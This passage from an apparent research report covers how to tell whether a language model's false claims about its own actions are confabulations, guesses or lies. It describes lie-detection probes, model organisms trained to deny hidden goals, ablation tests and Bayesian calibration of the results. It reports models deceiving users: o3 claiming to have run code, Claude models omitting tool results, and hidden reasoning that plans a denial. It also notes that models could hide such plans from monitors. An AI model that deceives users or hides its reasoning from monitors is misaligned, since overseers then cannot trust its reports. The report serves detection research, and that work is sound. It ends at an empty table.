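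As in that test, a careful liar could escape detection by answering at random. The model may also treat the situation as a possible test, because real employers seldom show chatbots such frank notes.

These results show how the model treats planted causes, so they are relevant to a disputed claim only if the situations are similar. To test o3's excuse, the investigator could replace a correct prime in the model's own turn with a number divisible by 3, then ask what went wrong. If the model blames a copying error, it has given o3's excuse without having anything to hide. It may instead disown the number, as Lindsey's models disowned the inserted word.

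### No connection to cut

A split-brain patient has lost a physical connection between the part of the brain that acted and the part that speaks. In a language model, the same network produces both the choice and the explanation, and it can use everything in its context while writing the explanation. The investigator can delete a note from that context, but this doesn't disconnect any part of the network.

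In the first arm, the model is therefore more like a person reading a diary with a missing page than a patient with a divided brain. The patient's right hemisphere had seen the snow, and his left hand could point to it. Once the note is removed, no record of the true cause remains, because the model answering the question has never processed the note.

After the investigator deletes the note, the model may also notice that its recommendation of Norvik looks slightly odd beside a better quote from Halden, and say that it made a mistake or that something is missing. The quotes should therefore be close enough that the model sometimes recommends Norvik without a note. If the investigator injected a concept instead of deleting text, the model might notice that too. Opus 4.1 noticed injected concepts in about a fifth of trials.

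The interpreter theory's explanation of why people invent reasons does not apply to models either. People may do it to relieve the stress of not understanding their own behaviour, but we need not assume that a model feels such stress to explain why it gives reasons. Its training text contains many questions that begin with "Why did you", and most of the answers give a reason.

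## Step five: look inside the model

The tests so far compare what a model writes under different conditions. They can show that it had the truth available, or that it used information it later left out. But whether a model knowingly writes a falsehood depends on what it represents while writing the claim, and the most direct evidence of that is in its activations. Reading them requires the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Llama or Qwen, but only OpenAI could look inside o3, and only Anthropic can look inside Fable 5.

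### How a probe works

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. Researchers collect statements that they have labelled as lies or as honest and record the model's activations at one layer and one token of each. They then search for a list of coefficients, w, and a constant, b, that make

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest statements. Here h is the list of activations, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding up the results. The search changes w and b in small steps to reduce a penalty, which is −ln p for each lie and −ln(1 − p) for each honest statement.

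A real layer has thousands of activations, but this example uses three. Suppose the search produces w = (1.5, −2.0, 0.5) and b = −0.4. For a statement with activations (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), the sum is 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.4, so p is 0.92. For a second statement with activations (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), the sum is 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.4 = −1.7, so p is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels only the first statement a lie.

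Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, also written AUROC, which is the area under a curve that plots lies caught against false alarms at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest statements score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

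A probe with a fairly good AUC may still lack a usable threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested a linear probe on models they had trained to lie and found a median AUC of 0.75. But when they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies, its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears, so a coin toss would score 0.5.

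### Four things a detector may pick up

A probe can use any difference between the lies and the honest statements in its training data, and four possible differences matter here. The model may represent a sentence's content as false, even when the model is honestly describing a popular myth. It may register that it lacks the knowledge to answer. It may register that its assertion conflicts with what it represents as true. Or it may represent what the listener will come to believe and what that belief would achieve.

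The explanations for a fabricated claim predict different combinations:

| Explanation | Content represented as false | Lack of knowledge registered | Conflict between assertion and what the model represents as true | Listener's future belief represented, and used to choose the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | No | No | No | No |
| Guess presented as fact | No | Yes | No | Possible |
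| Knowing falsehood without deception | Yes | Not required | Yes | No |
| Deception | Yes | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Status of the test | Already run on models | Already run on models | Already run on models | Proposed here |

The last column is based on Shi and colleagues' prediction that strategic deception leaves a representation of the recipient's beliefs, and of the value of misrepresenting things to that person, in addition to any encoding of the correct answer. None of the detectors described below isolates one. Such a representation would also be hard to interpret, because a good teacher also represents what a pupil will believe.

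A confabulation should show none of the four signals, so the only internal evidence for it is that they are missing. A missing signal is informative only if the detector has already found that signal in the same model.

### Whether a model registers what it does not know

Ferrando and colleagues found a signal of this kind in Gemma 2 in 2025. They identified features (patterns of activations that researchers have linked to concepts) that correspond to known entities, such as famous people, and suppress refusals, according to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026). Another group confirmed the finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This suggests that a model may confabulate when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has not stored the fact in question.

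Kazei's own study, from November 2026, tested whether a model's activations, before it writes any tokens, reveal what it is about to do. The study used 784 questions about famous facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong.

A probe may be detecting features of the question rather than what the model knows. A question that mentions 2025, for instance, is likely to get a refusal. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its year, length and keywords. The probe distinguished refusals from wrong answers better than the best of these classifiers, by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B its lead was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

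The activations of two of the models therefore carry information about whether the model is about to refuse. This does not mean that the models registered a gap in their knowledge, because all of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and Kazei concludes that this cue triggered them. In predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the probe improved on classifiers that used only the question by no more than about three points. On two other sets of questions, Llama's probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points. An investigator therefore has to show that the signal exists in the model under suspicion.

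Kazei also searched Qwen's activations for a confabulation feature and found no single concentrated one. When Qwen confabulated, it seemed to be making its default attempt to answer without having the fact. The table predicts this result, which means an investigator probably can't settle a case by finding such a feature.

Knowledge signals are more useful when a model denies knowing something. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied replies to hazardous questions, where a model may deny knowing an answer it has been shown to know. Of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies on this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. A published probe scored 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

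To remove the influence of wording, the researchers compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama there were 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They then built a detector in three stages:

1. They collected 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private, unrecorded details of real places.
2. They inserted the same denial after every question.
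3. They subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones.

The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a reply scores high if its activations point that way. The researchers also scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions and checked whether their own direction's result fell outside the middle 95% of the random results. Their direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Some of the signal may come from differences in subject and form between the two sets of questions, which were large enough that a text classifier could tell the sets apart 95% of the time.

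This detector measures whether the model knows the answer. It detects a lie only because a model that denies what it knows is saying something false. It can't be applied in the same way to o3, which claimed to have done something it hadn't.

### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to detect the conflict itself, using 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model represents as false. In a typical transcript, a model answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the model replies yes or no. The transcript usually shows which replies are false, so the researchers did not have to guess what each model believed.

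They then tested the probes on falsehoods that no reader could detect from the text. Two model organisms each denied having a particular hidden goal. One had been trained to pursue that goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other had a different goal and was telling the truth. The researchers removed the hidden reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Their probe distinguished the two sets of activations with an AUC of 99.5%. At the threshold they used, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

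This probe was a small neural network, more complex than a logistic regression, that combined activations from six layers and many tokens. To score a denial, the researchers could add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", insert first "Yes." and then "No." as the model's reply, and take the difference between the two scores. This cancels anything about the conversation that affects both scores equally.

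The result is strong evidence that activations can contain information about honesty that the text does not. However, the two organisms have different weights, so a probe could in principle separate them by some other difference between the models. A comparison within each organism avoids this problem. The researchers asked each organism about goals it had and goals it did not have, and on five of the eight, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUC between 90.4% and 99.7%. The subject of the denial varied in this comparison but not in the one between two organisms. Neither the difference in weights nor the difference in subject can explain both results, so the probe is probably responding at least partly to falsehood.

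A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Across the eight organisms, the median AUC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the probe. The method is worth trying when an investigator can obtain token probabilities but not activations, since a model that writes "Yes" may still give "No" a higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer.

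Other results give reason not to trust any probe on a new kind of lie. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on several kinds of deception in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*. Cooney and colleagues later found an error in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe in their replication caught 73.2% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with a reported figure of at least 96%.

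Cooney and colleagues also compared lies that a prompt requested with lies that training instilled. They built 13 model organisms and checked each one's hidden reasoning for the belief it denied. Three detectors based on activations or token probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on requested lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on eight organisms, seven of them from this collection. This suggests that more varied training data and larger probes help, although they reported AUC, which is a more forgiving measure than balanced accuracy.

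For a claim like o3's, a probe would have to work on false reports of the model's own actions. The investigator should first test it on reports that the log shows to be true or false and that the model had every reason to get right. If the probe fails on those reports, it can't help with the disputed claim.

### The claim that made-up answers activate deception features

In March 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that when researchers look inside a model that is making something up, they find features related to deception. If this were right, it would be the best evidence yet that fabricated claims are lies. Alexander had planned to call the post "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. A model that names "John Smith" as the negotiator of a treaty has no better answer to hide. He now compares the model to a student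 who guesses because a blank answer earns nothing, which this report calls a guess presented as fact.

Alexander made the same claim in stronger words in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Road To Honest AI*. He wrote, "Turns out they're lying". His reason was that the internal pattern for honesty goes down whenever a model hallucinates. The post cites *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, as the source of the claim, and the 2026 version probably draws on the same paper.

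Zou and colleagues recorded a model's activations while it completed statements under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and derived an honesty direction from the difference. They turned this into a lie detector by adding up low honesty scores across several layers. The detector responded to deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations and misleading information, and even to the model writing about lying, for example in a phrase about a grade so high "that it would raise suspicion". The study therefore supports the observation that a lie detector responds to made-up answers, but it does not show that those answers are lies, because the detector responds to several different things.

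*Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* rebuilt the detector for Mistral-7B and tested what else set it off. The detector detected lies that the prompt requested. It also responded to invented answers, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion", which does not exist. But it responded to requested fiction too, and to code and simple arithmetic that the model got right. Its result for a question about how many dollars remain after spending 3 out of 10 changed when "dollars" was replaced with "qubiots", a made-up word. It also responded more to "No" than to "Yes" as an answer to the same question.

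The post suggests that the detector picks up anything other than the retrieval of a stored fact. A correct sum about qubiots is neither a lie nor a guess, so a high score on a made-up answer doesn't show that the answer is either. The model may also have taken the potion as an invitation to write fantasy. When the questions were less obviously fictional, such as who wrote a nonexistent book, made-up answers still scored differently from factual ones, but by less. Adding fiction to the training data stopped the detector from responding to fiction, but it still responded to reasoning.

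A difference in activations between a model's made-up and accurate answers is not enough to show that the model represents the made-up ones as false. A reader of Astral Codex Ten cited two brain-imaging studies, from 2001 and 2004, in which activity differed between true and false memories even though people endorsed both. Brain activity can apparently differ in this way without the person knowing that a memory is false, and the same could be true of a model's activations.

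A fairer test of the claim, proposed here, would use the same detector to score five sets of statements: lies about facts the model knows, made-up answers to questions it can't answer, fiction written on request, correct answers to unfamiliar problems, and correct answers from memory. If made-up answers scored like lies, while fiction and answers to unfamiliar problems scored like answers from memory, the result would support the claim. If all four other sets scored higher than answers from memory, the detector would be responding to invention or novelty. For the results to support Alexander's revised view, a separate detector for lack of knowledge should also respond to the made-up answers.

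### A tool result the model left out

Developers have started to use internal evidence when they assess their models. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had experimented with several methods for examining a model's internals as practical tools for the alignment assessment. These included attribution graphs, which trace how one internal feature influences another, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

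A case involving Opus 4.6 closely resembles the one that started this inquiry. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, researchers manipulated a code tool so that it returned 492. The model instead answered 491, which it had correctly calculated itself, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The study that reports the case, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, uses natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text.

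A log can show that the tool returned 492 and the model wrote 491, but not where 491 came from. If the model calculated 491 itself, it probably didn't misread the tool's output. Writing "The tool returned 491" would be false, and knowingly so if the model still represented 492 as the tool's result while writing it. "The answer is 491" would be true, and many people who trust their own arithmetic more than a faulty calculator would also just give the answer.

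The researchers acknowledge that the translations regularly contain invented details, so they corroborate their case findings with independent methods. An investigator should do the same, and should not treat a translated phrase such as "the model wants to hide this" as proof of deception.

The previous model had a clearer reason to conceal a tool result. According to a blog summary, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), testers told the model that users could not see its search results, then planted results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The summary reports some instances of "lying by omission". The secrecy and the embarrassing content make concealment more plausible here than with 491, but that evidence comes from the set-up, not the activations.

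### Whether anyone can label a lie

Every lie detector depends on labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because such a label is a claim about what the model believes and intends. They identify three sources of error.

Some misleading behaviour is reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be doing something similar. One could test whether a dog that whines at the door is trying to mislead its owner by seeing whether it stops when the owner is plainly sceptical. The same kind of test works for models, but each behaviour requires a series of experiments.

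Role-play is another. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, the benchmark used in step one, in which it played a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. It answered with stage directions, such as "I snap to attention", then assured the President that the documents were safe. This would be scored as dishonest on MASK, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often named AI safety researchers.

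Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of it. It did not stick to the claim in the same way when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". If the plain instruction changed Gemini's belief about itself, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a probe trained with that answer labelled as a lie would learn to flag sincere statements.

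Hollinsworth and colleagues respond by leaving out intent and labelling only knowing falsehoods. Smith and colleagues had considered this and thought it helpful but incomplete, because the label still depends on what the model believes. For example, training with a trigger might teach a model that the trigger changes which answer is right. The same problem arises with the Bird Labs model from step one, where the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free-tier customers. The 2% rate is a failure of the probe only if the model was lying to both groups.

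Cooney and colleagues try to verify the belief instead. One of their organisms had learned to treat its user as a woman and deny knowing the user's gender. When it translated a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", so it was using the belief in a task that did not ask about it. Across unfamiliar tasks such as this, the better pair of organisms behaved as intended 78% of the time. The researchers admit that the method is circular, since showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so their collection can include only lies that are detectable in some way.

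Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, show how much labels can matter. They collected 12 kinds of lies, and a check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels. Models trained to say whether they had lied reached an AUC of 0.95 on the kinds of lies included in training and about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

One of their explanations is that some of the "lies" were confabulations. In one setting, a star marked the supposedly correct option, and the model chose it and then justified the choice without mentioning the star. The researchers had labelled such justifications as lies. But if the process that wrote the justification had no access to the star's influence, there was no knowing falsehood to detect. Although they did not test this by looking inside the models, the possibility is a serious problem for anyone using a lie detector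 to rule out confabulation, because the detector may have learned from confabulations labelled as lies.

These replies make it reasonable to label some statements as knowing falsehoods, especially where the context states the truth and the model uses it in other tasks, but they don't provide labels for intent. An investigator who reports a high probe score should therefore say that the model probably represented its claim as false, and look elsewhere for evidence that it meant to mislead.

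### What hidden reasoning shows

Hidden reasoning is easier to read than activations, and it sometimes contains an explicit plan to deceive. When a user asked the organism in the gender experiment whether it believed the user was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning, "I do know the user is female", and added that it should deny this in its output. It then did so. This passage shows that the model had the information, represented the denial as false and planned it. Smith and colleagues agree that the label is usually unambiguous when a model clearly states an intent to deceive.

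The passage has to be about the claim in dispute, unlike o3's line about fabricating an answer to a puzzle. A plan to state something false may be part of writing fiction or playing a role, so the investigator should look for a reference to what the user will believe. For example, "I'll say I ran it, so they trust the number" would be evidence of deception, while "The character would say he ran it" would not.

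A missing plan is much weaker evidence. Models do not always write down what influences their answers, and future models may learn to leave incriminating plans out of their reasoning or encode them. In 2025 Smith and colleagues noted that the most sophisticated deception they knew of still relied on written reasoning, which suggests that an elaborate scheme by a model of that time would probably have left traces there. But a model hardly needs a written plan to produce a single short sentence like "I tested the number in code."

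Researchers can also overestimate how well reading a model's reasoning detects lies. A judge model that read the reasoning of Cooney and colleagues' organisms reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above the other detectors. But the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning showed a trace of the belief, which favours a judge that reads the reasoning. If investigators label every lie without a written plan as honest, they cannot measure how many such lies a detector misses.

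Reasoning that contains an honest mistake is more informative than reasoning that contains nothing. If o3 had written in its reasoning, with no sign of doubt, that it had run a script and seen the word "True", it would have been repeating its own invention to the user. This would favour confabulation, provided o3 had no reason to write its reasoning for an audience.

### Suppress the representation and see what changes

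A probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that a representation affects the model's claim, the investigator has to change the representation and see whether the claim changes. Doctors can't do this with a confabulating patient, because nobody can remove one pattern of activity from a brain and replay the same moment.

Researchers have already steered models in this way. Zou and colleagues made a model answer honestly when the prompt told it to lie, and lie about the tallest mountain when it would otherwise have been honest. Kazei pushed Qwen's activations towards refusal, and most of its confabulations then began like refusals, often with the word "As", but only about a third went on to become real refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced the same proportion, so the steering had mainly changed how the reply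 started.

Kazei's result is a reason to remove a signal instead of adding one. Adding a strong refusal signal can change an answer even if the model had registered no doubt, so the change reveals little about why the model gave its original answer. Removing a signal should have a specific effect only if the signal was present and the model was using it.

If v is a direction of length 1, the investigator removes it from the activations h with

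h′ = h − (h·v)v

In the earlier example, w has a length of about 2.55. Removing its direction from the activations changes them from (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) to about (0.15, 0.36, 0.98). The sum w·h′ is then zero, so the probe's output falls from 0.92 to 0.40, and it would be 0.40 for any other statement too.

If an investigator removes one direction and the model's behavior doesn't change, the model may be using other directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed the direction that best separated deceptive from honest answers and trained a new probe on what remained. They found about 20 such directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models.

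The test proposed here uses an open model that has no code tool but sometimes claims to have run code:

1. Find the directions that separate knowing falsehoods from honest statements, using data unrelated to the disputed claim.
2. Collect 100 conversations in which the user has just asked whether the model ran a test, and remove these directions at every token while it answers.
3. Repeat this with the same number of random directions, 200 times.
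4. Apply the same edits to a version of the model that has a code tool and did run the tests.
5. Apply them to a model organism that is known to lie about its actions.

Once the edit removes the signal that marks its statement as false, a lying model might tell the truth or might repeat the falsehood anyway. Testing the edit on the organism shows which happens. The organism should come from the same base model, so that the directions have a good chance of playing the same role in both models.

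Imagine these results:

| Edit | False claims to have run a test, out of 100 | True claims to have run a test, out of 100 | Lies by the organism, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 95 | 97 |
| Random directions, middle 95% of results | 73–86 | 90–98 | 92–99 |
| Suspected directions | 31 | 93 | 24 |

The false claims fall far below the range for random directions, while the true claims hardly change, so the edit has not just damaged the model or made it deny having run anything. Together with the effect on the organism, this would be good evidence that the false claims and lies depend on the same representation, which confabulation does not predict.

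If the false claims had fallen only to 78 while the organism's lies still fell to 24, the suspected representation would probably not be the cause of those claims, which would favour confabulation or a guess presented as fact. If the organism's lies had stayed at 95, the edit would have failed on a known lie, so the result for the disputed claims would not be evidence either way. If the true claims had dropped to 40, the edit would have affected all claims about tests.

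The investigator should also control for the way replies begin, by giving an unedited copy of the model the opening words that became common after the edit and letting it continue. If false claims fall just as much, the edit may have worked through those words alone, as it did for Kazei.

A guess presented as fact needs a different edit, because in this case the model represents its lack of support for the claim. The investigator removes the directions that represent lack of knowledge, then asks the model how confident it is that it ran the test. Its stated confidence should rise if it had represented doubt, and stay about the same if it was confabulating, because then there was no doubt to remove. As a control, the investigator makes the same edit on questions where the model's answers express uncertainty. If the directions are the right ones, the edit should raise its stated confidence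 on these questions.

Even the clearest result in the imagined table does not show why the model made the claim. A model playing an assistant who runs code might also use the representation that marks a statement as false. To connect the claim with an intent to mislead, the investigator would first have to find a representation of what the user will believe, then suppress it.

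## Step six: weigh the results and reach a verdict

The tests will often disagree. A model may defend its claim less firmly to a user who can read the log, which suggests deception, while a probe finds no sign that the model represents the claim as false. To weigh these results, an investigator needs to know how often each one occurs in models that lie and in models that don't. Nobody has measured this for most of the tests, so the investigator should first run them on models known to lie or not to lie.

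### Calibrate on three known models

The calibration proposed here involves training three model organisms from one open model. None can run code, but all three sometimes say they have.

- The **misinformed model** learns from invented documents that a program checks each of its answers in the background. Its claims to have run a test should be sincere.
- The **lying model** learns from similar documents that it cannot run code. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for telling users that it ran a test.
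- The **uninformed model** learns from documents of the same length and style about other software, so neither its training nor its context reveals whether it can run code.

The confabulations and guesses come from the uninformed model. To sort them, the investigator offers "I can't tell" as an answer, as in step four. If the model then drops a claim, the investigator counts it as a guess presented as fact, and otherwise as a confabulation. This sorting is rough because a model may drop a claim only because it tends to go along with suggestions.

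The misinformed model doesn't confabulate in the strict sense, since its training documents support its claim. It serves as a check on the tests. If a test flags the misinformed model as often as the lying one, the test is responding to false statements in general and can't detect lies.

The investigator also has to confirm that the training worked. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) checks a model's default belief much as MASK does, by asking each question five times with no incentive to lie. If the investigator asks each model in this way whether it can run code, the misinformed model should always answer yes, the lying model should always answer no, and the uninformed model's answers should vary.

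Even a consistent answer may not be enough. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or may produce it as a reflex. The lying model should therefore also get tasks that depend on its belief but don't mention it. For example, if a user wants 10,000 numbers checked by noon, a model that knows it can't run code should offer a script for the user to run.

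Training can also leave marks in a model's activations that have nothing to do with lying, and a probe could learn to recognise these marks instead of the lie. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such marks in 33 organisms, strong enough to reveal what each was trained to do. The researchers recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data. Giving all three models similar documents should help too.

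The investigator then runs every test on all three models. Whoever scores the replies should not know which model wrote them.

### From counts to a probability

Suppose a test flags 32 of 40 claims by the lying model and 4 of 40 confabulations by the uninformed model. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this calculation. The likelihood ratio is

(32/40) / (4/40) = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8

so a flag is eight times as probable if the model is lying as it is if the model is confabulating. To apply the ratio, the investigator multiplies it by the prior odds, which are the odds of deception before the test. If one fabricated claim in ten is a deception, the prior odds are 1 to 9. After a flag they are 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8/17, or 47%.

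Suppose a second, independent test gives a result four times as common among confabulators as among liars. Its likelihood ratio is 0.25, which lowers the odds of deception to 2 to 9 and the probability to 18%.

The probability is only 47%, even though 32 of the 36 flags in the calibration (89%) were correct, because half of the calibration claims were lies, compared with a tenth of the claims under investigation. Tests for feigned memory loss have the same problem. In *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, 90 of 156 participants were told to simulate a brain injury. One cut-off on a recognition task caught 42% of them and cleared 86% of the others, so 80% of the people it flagged were simulating. If only 15% of the participants had been simulating, about 35% of the people flagged would have been simulators.

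Clinicians at least have estimates of how common feigning and other invalid performance are. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, report that an early survey of neuropsychologists gave an estimate of 8% of general referrals, while a later one gave a median of 15%. The best-researched tests detect 69% of invalid performances on average and pass 90% of valid ones, a likelihood ratio of 6.9. A failed test would therefore mean a 38% chance of invalid performance if the base rate is 8%, and a 55% chance if it is 15%.

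No comparable estimate exists for deception in models. OpenAI's deception rates can't serve as one because they include statements that were misleading without the model intending it. An investigator should therefore report the likelihood ratio and show the result for several priors. The two invented tests above have a combined ratio of 2, which raises a prior of 10% to 18% and a prior of 50% to 67%.

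The likelihood ratio of 8 is uncertain because it is based on only four false alarms. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21, so with a prior of 10%, the probability after a flag could be anywhere from 26% to 70%.

The calculation has also left out guesses presented as fact. If the test flags 40% of those, the result changes considerably:

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of a flag | Product | Probability after a flag |
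|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 60% | 10% | 0.06 | 23% |
| Guess presented as fact | 30% | 40% | 0.12 | 46% |
| Deception | 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 31% |

Each final figure is the corresponding product divided by 0.26, the sum of the products. Deception falls from 47% to 31%, and a guess becomes the most likely explanation. An investigator who calibrates the test only on cases of deception and confabulation will overestimate deception whenever guesses also produce positive results.

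### Two tests that measure the same thing

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the tests are independent. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on forensic reporting, gives the example of three findings with a ratio of 5 each, which multiply to 125 if none influences the others.

Suppose an investigator scores the same replies with a probe and with the "Yes" and "No" probabilities from step five, and each method has a ratio of 8. If both methods flag exactly the same replies, the second adds nothing, and a flag raises a 10% prior probability of a lie to 47%. Multiplying the ratios to get 64 would wrongly raise it to 88%. If 30 of 40 lies and 3 of 40 confabulations get flagged by both methods, a double flag has a ratio of 10, which raises the probability to 53%.

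The simplest remedy is to count how often the results occur together in the known models, as in that last example. If there are too few conversations for that, *Honey authenticity* suggests the conservative rule of including only one result from a strongly correlated group.

The investigator has to check whether the tests' results are correlated among the liars and among the confabulators separately. Any two good tests will agree across the whole collection because both respond to lying, but it is a problem if they also make the same mistakes. *Optimising classification of Parkinson's disease* reported the correlations between its tests separately for patients and healthy people, and treated the ratios as safe to multiply only after finding those correlations close to zero (−0.03 to 0.07).

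*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that repeating a test eventually gives an accurate diagnosis as long as the results are independent given the patient's true state. Twenty replies from one model to one question may not be independent in this way, because they may all share the same quirk. Combining a forced-choice test with a probe is better, because the first uses the model's answers and the second uses its activations.

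### When the suspect lies differently

A model that learned to lie without anyone intending it may differ from one that researchers trained to lie. Suppose the test catches only 12 of 40 lies from the first kind of model, instead of 32. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of deception from a prior of 10% to 25%. The absence of a flag lowers it only to about 8%, instead of about 2%.

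There is some evidence that how a model came to lie affects how well a probe detects it. One of Cooney and colleagues' probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a system prompt told the model to keep the user's gender secret, but its median across the model organisms they trained was 0.65. They think the training itself probably caused the drop. They trained these organisms to imitate a model whose prompt described the hidden behaviour, and they warn that lying could emerge at any stage of a real model's training and look different inside the model. Smith and colleagues add that a reflex and a strategic deception may have little in common internally.

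Results are more encouraging for falsehoods that researchers did not train into the model. On politically sensitive questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 98% on every model tested except the smallest. An investigator should look for similar cases in the suspect model, such as false reports about an action still in its context, and calibrate the probes on those too.

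Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful alongside other evidence, from a strong hope, that they will support claims about a model's beliefs with something like 95% confidence. They consider the strong hope well beyond the reach of current methods. Getting from 10% to 95% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 171, which would require three independent tests with a ratio of 8 each.

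### What each result is worth

Until someone carries out this calibration, the ratings in the table below are only judgements. A decisive result should almost never occur under any explanation except the one it supports. A suggestive result is more common under some explanations than others, and an uninformative one is about equally common under all three.

| Result | Confabulation | Guess presented as fact | Deception | Status of the test |
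|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stands by the claim, or apologises, after a challenge | Uninformative | Uninformative | Uninformative | Already run on models |
| Neutral answers scatter and never include the truth | Suggestive, for | Suggestive, for | Suggestive, against | Already run on models |
| Neutral answers are always true, and only pressure produces the falsehood | Suggestive, against | Suggestive, against | Suggestive, for | Already run on models |
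| Score far below chance on a forced choice | Decisive, against | Decisive, against | Suggestive, for | Run only on people; version for models proposed here |
| Weaker defence to a user who can read the log | Suggestive, against | Suggestive, for | Suggestive, for | Proposed here |
| Agent relies on the claim at a cost, with nobody watching | Suggestive, for | Suggestive, against | Suggestive, against | Run only on people; version for models proposed here |
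| Account becomes accurate once the old reasoning is back | Suggestive, for | Suggestive, for | Suggestive, against | Proposed here |
| Model admits the falsehood when it reads its own transcript as a document | Suggestive, for | Uninformative | Suggestive, against | Proposed here |
| Model credits inventions to a tool even when that brings no advantage | Suggestive, for | Uninformative | Suggestive, against | Two-source version already run on models; version with incentives proposed here |
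| Probe marks the claim as false, after succeeding on similar claims | Suggestive, against | Suggestive, against | Suggestive, for | Already run on models |
| Lack of knowledge registered, but no conflict with the truth | Suggestive, against | Suggestive, for | Suggestive, against | Already run on models |
| Removing the "false" directions stops the claim and an organism's known lies | Suggestive, against | Suggestive, against | Suggestive, for | Proposed here |
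| Hidden reasoning calls the claim false and plans to make the user believe it | Decisive, against | Decisive, against | Decisive, for | Already run on models |
| Hidden reasoning contains no such plan | Uninformative | Uninformative | Uninformative | Already run on models |

A decisive result applies only to the claim tested. If a model avoids the right answers about a file, it has used what it read there, but this doesn't show whether it lied about running code. Several results that count towards deception would also occur if the model knowingly said something false as part of a role.

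No result is decisive for confabulation. The case for it has to come from tests that would probably have exposed a lie and didn't.

### The o3 transcript, turn by turn

In the prime number conversation, o3 made three false claims about its actions. Nobody has published results from applying the following tests to any of these claims, and the versions in the table are this report's own proposals. OpenAI would have to run the first two tests, because they require access to o3's hidden reasoning.

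| Claim | What the published record settles | Most useful missing test | What the results would have meant |
|---|---|---|---|
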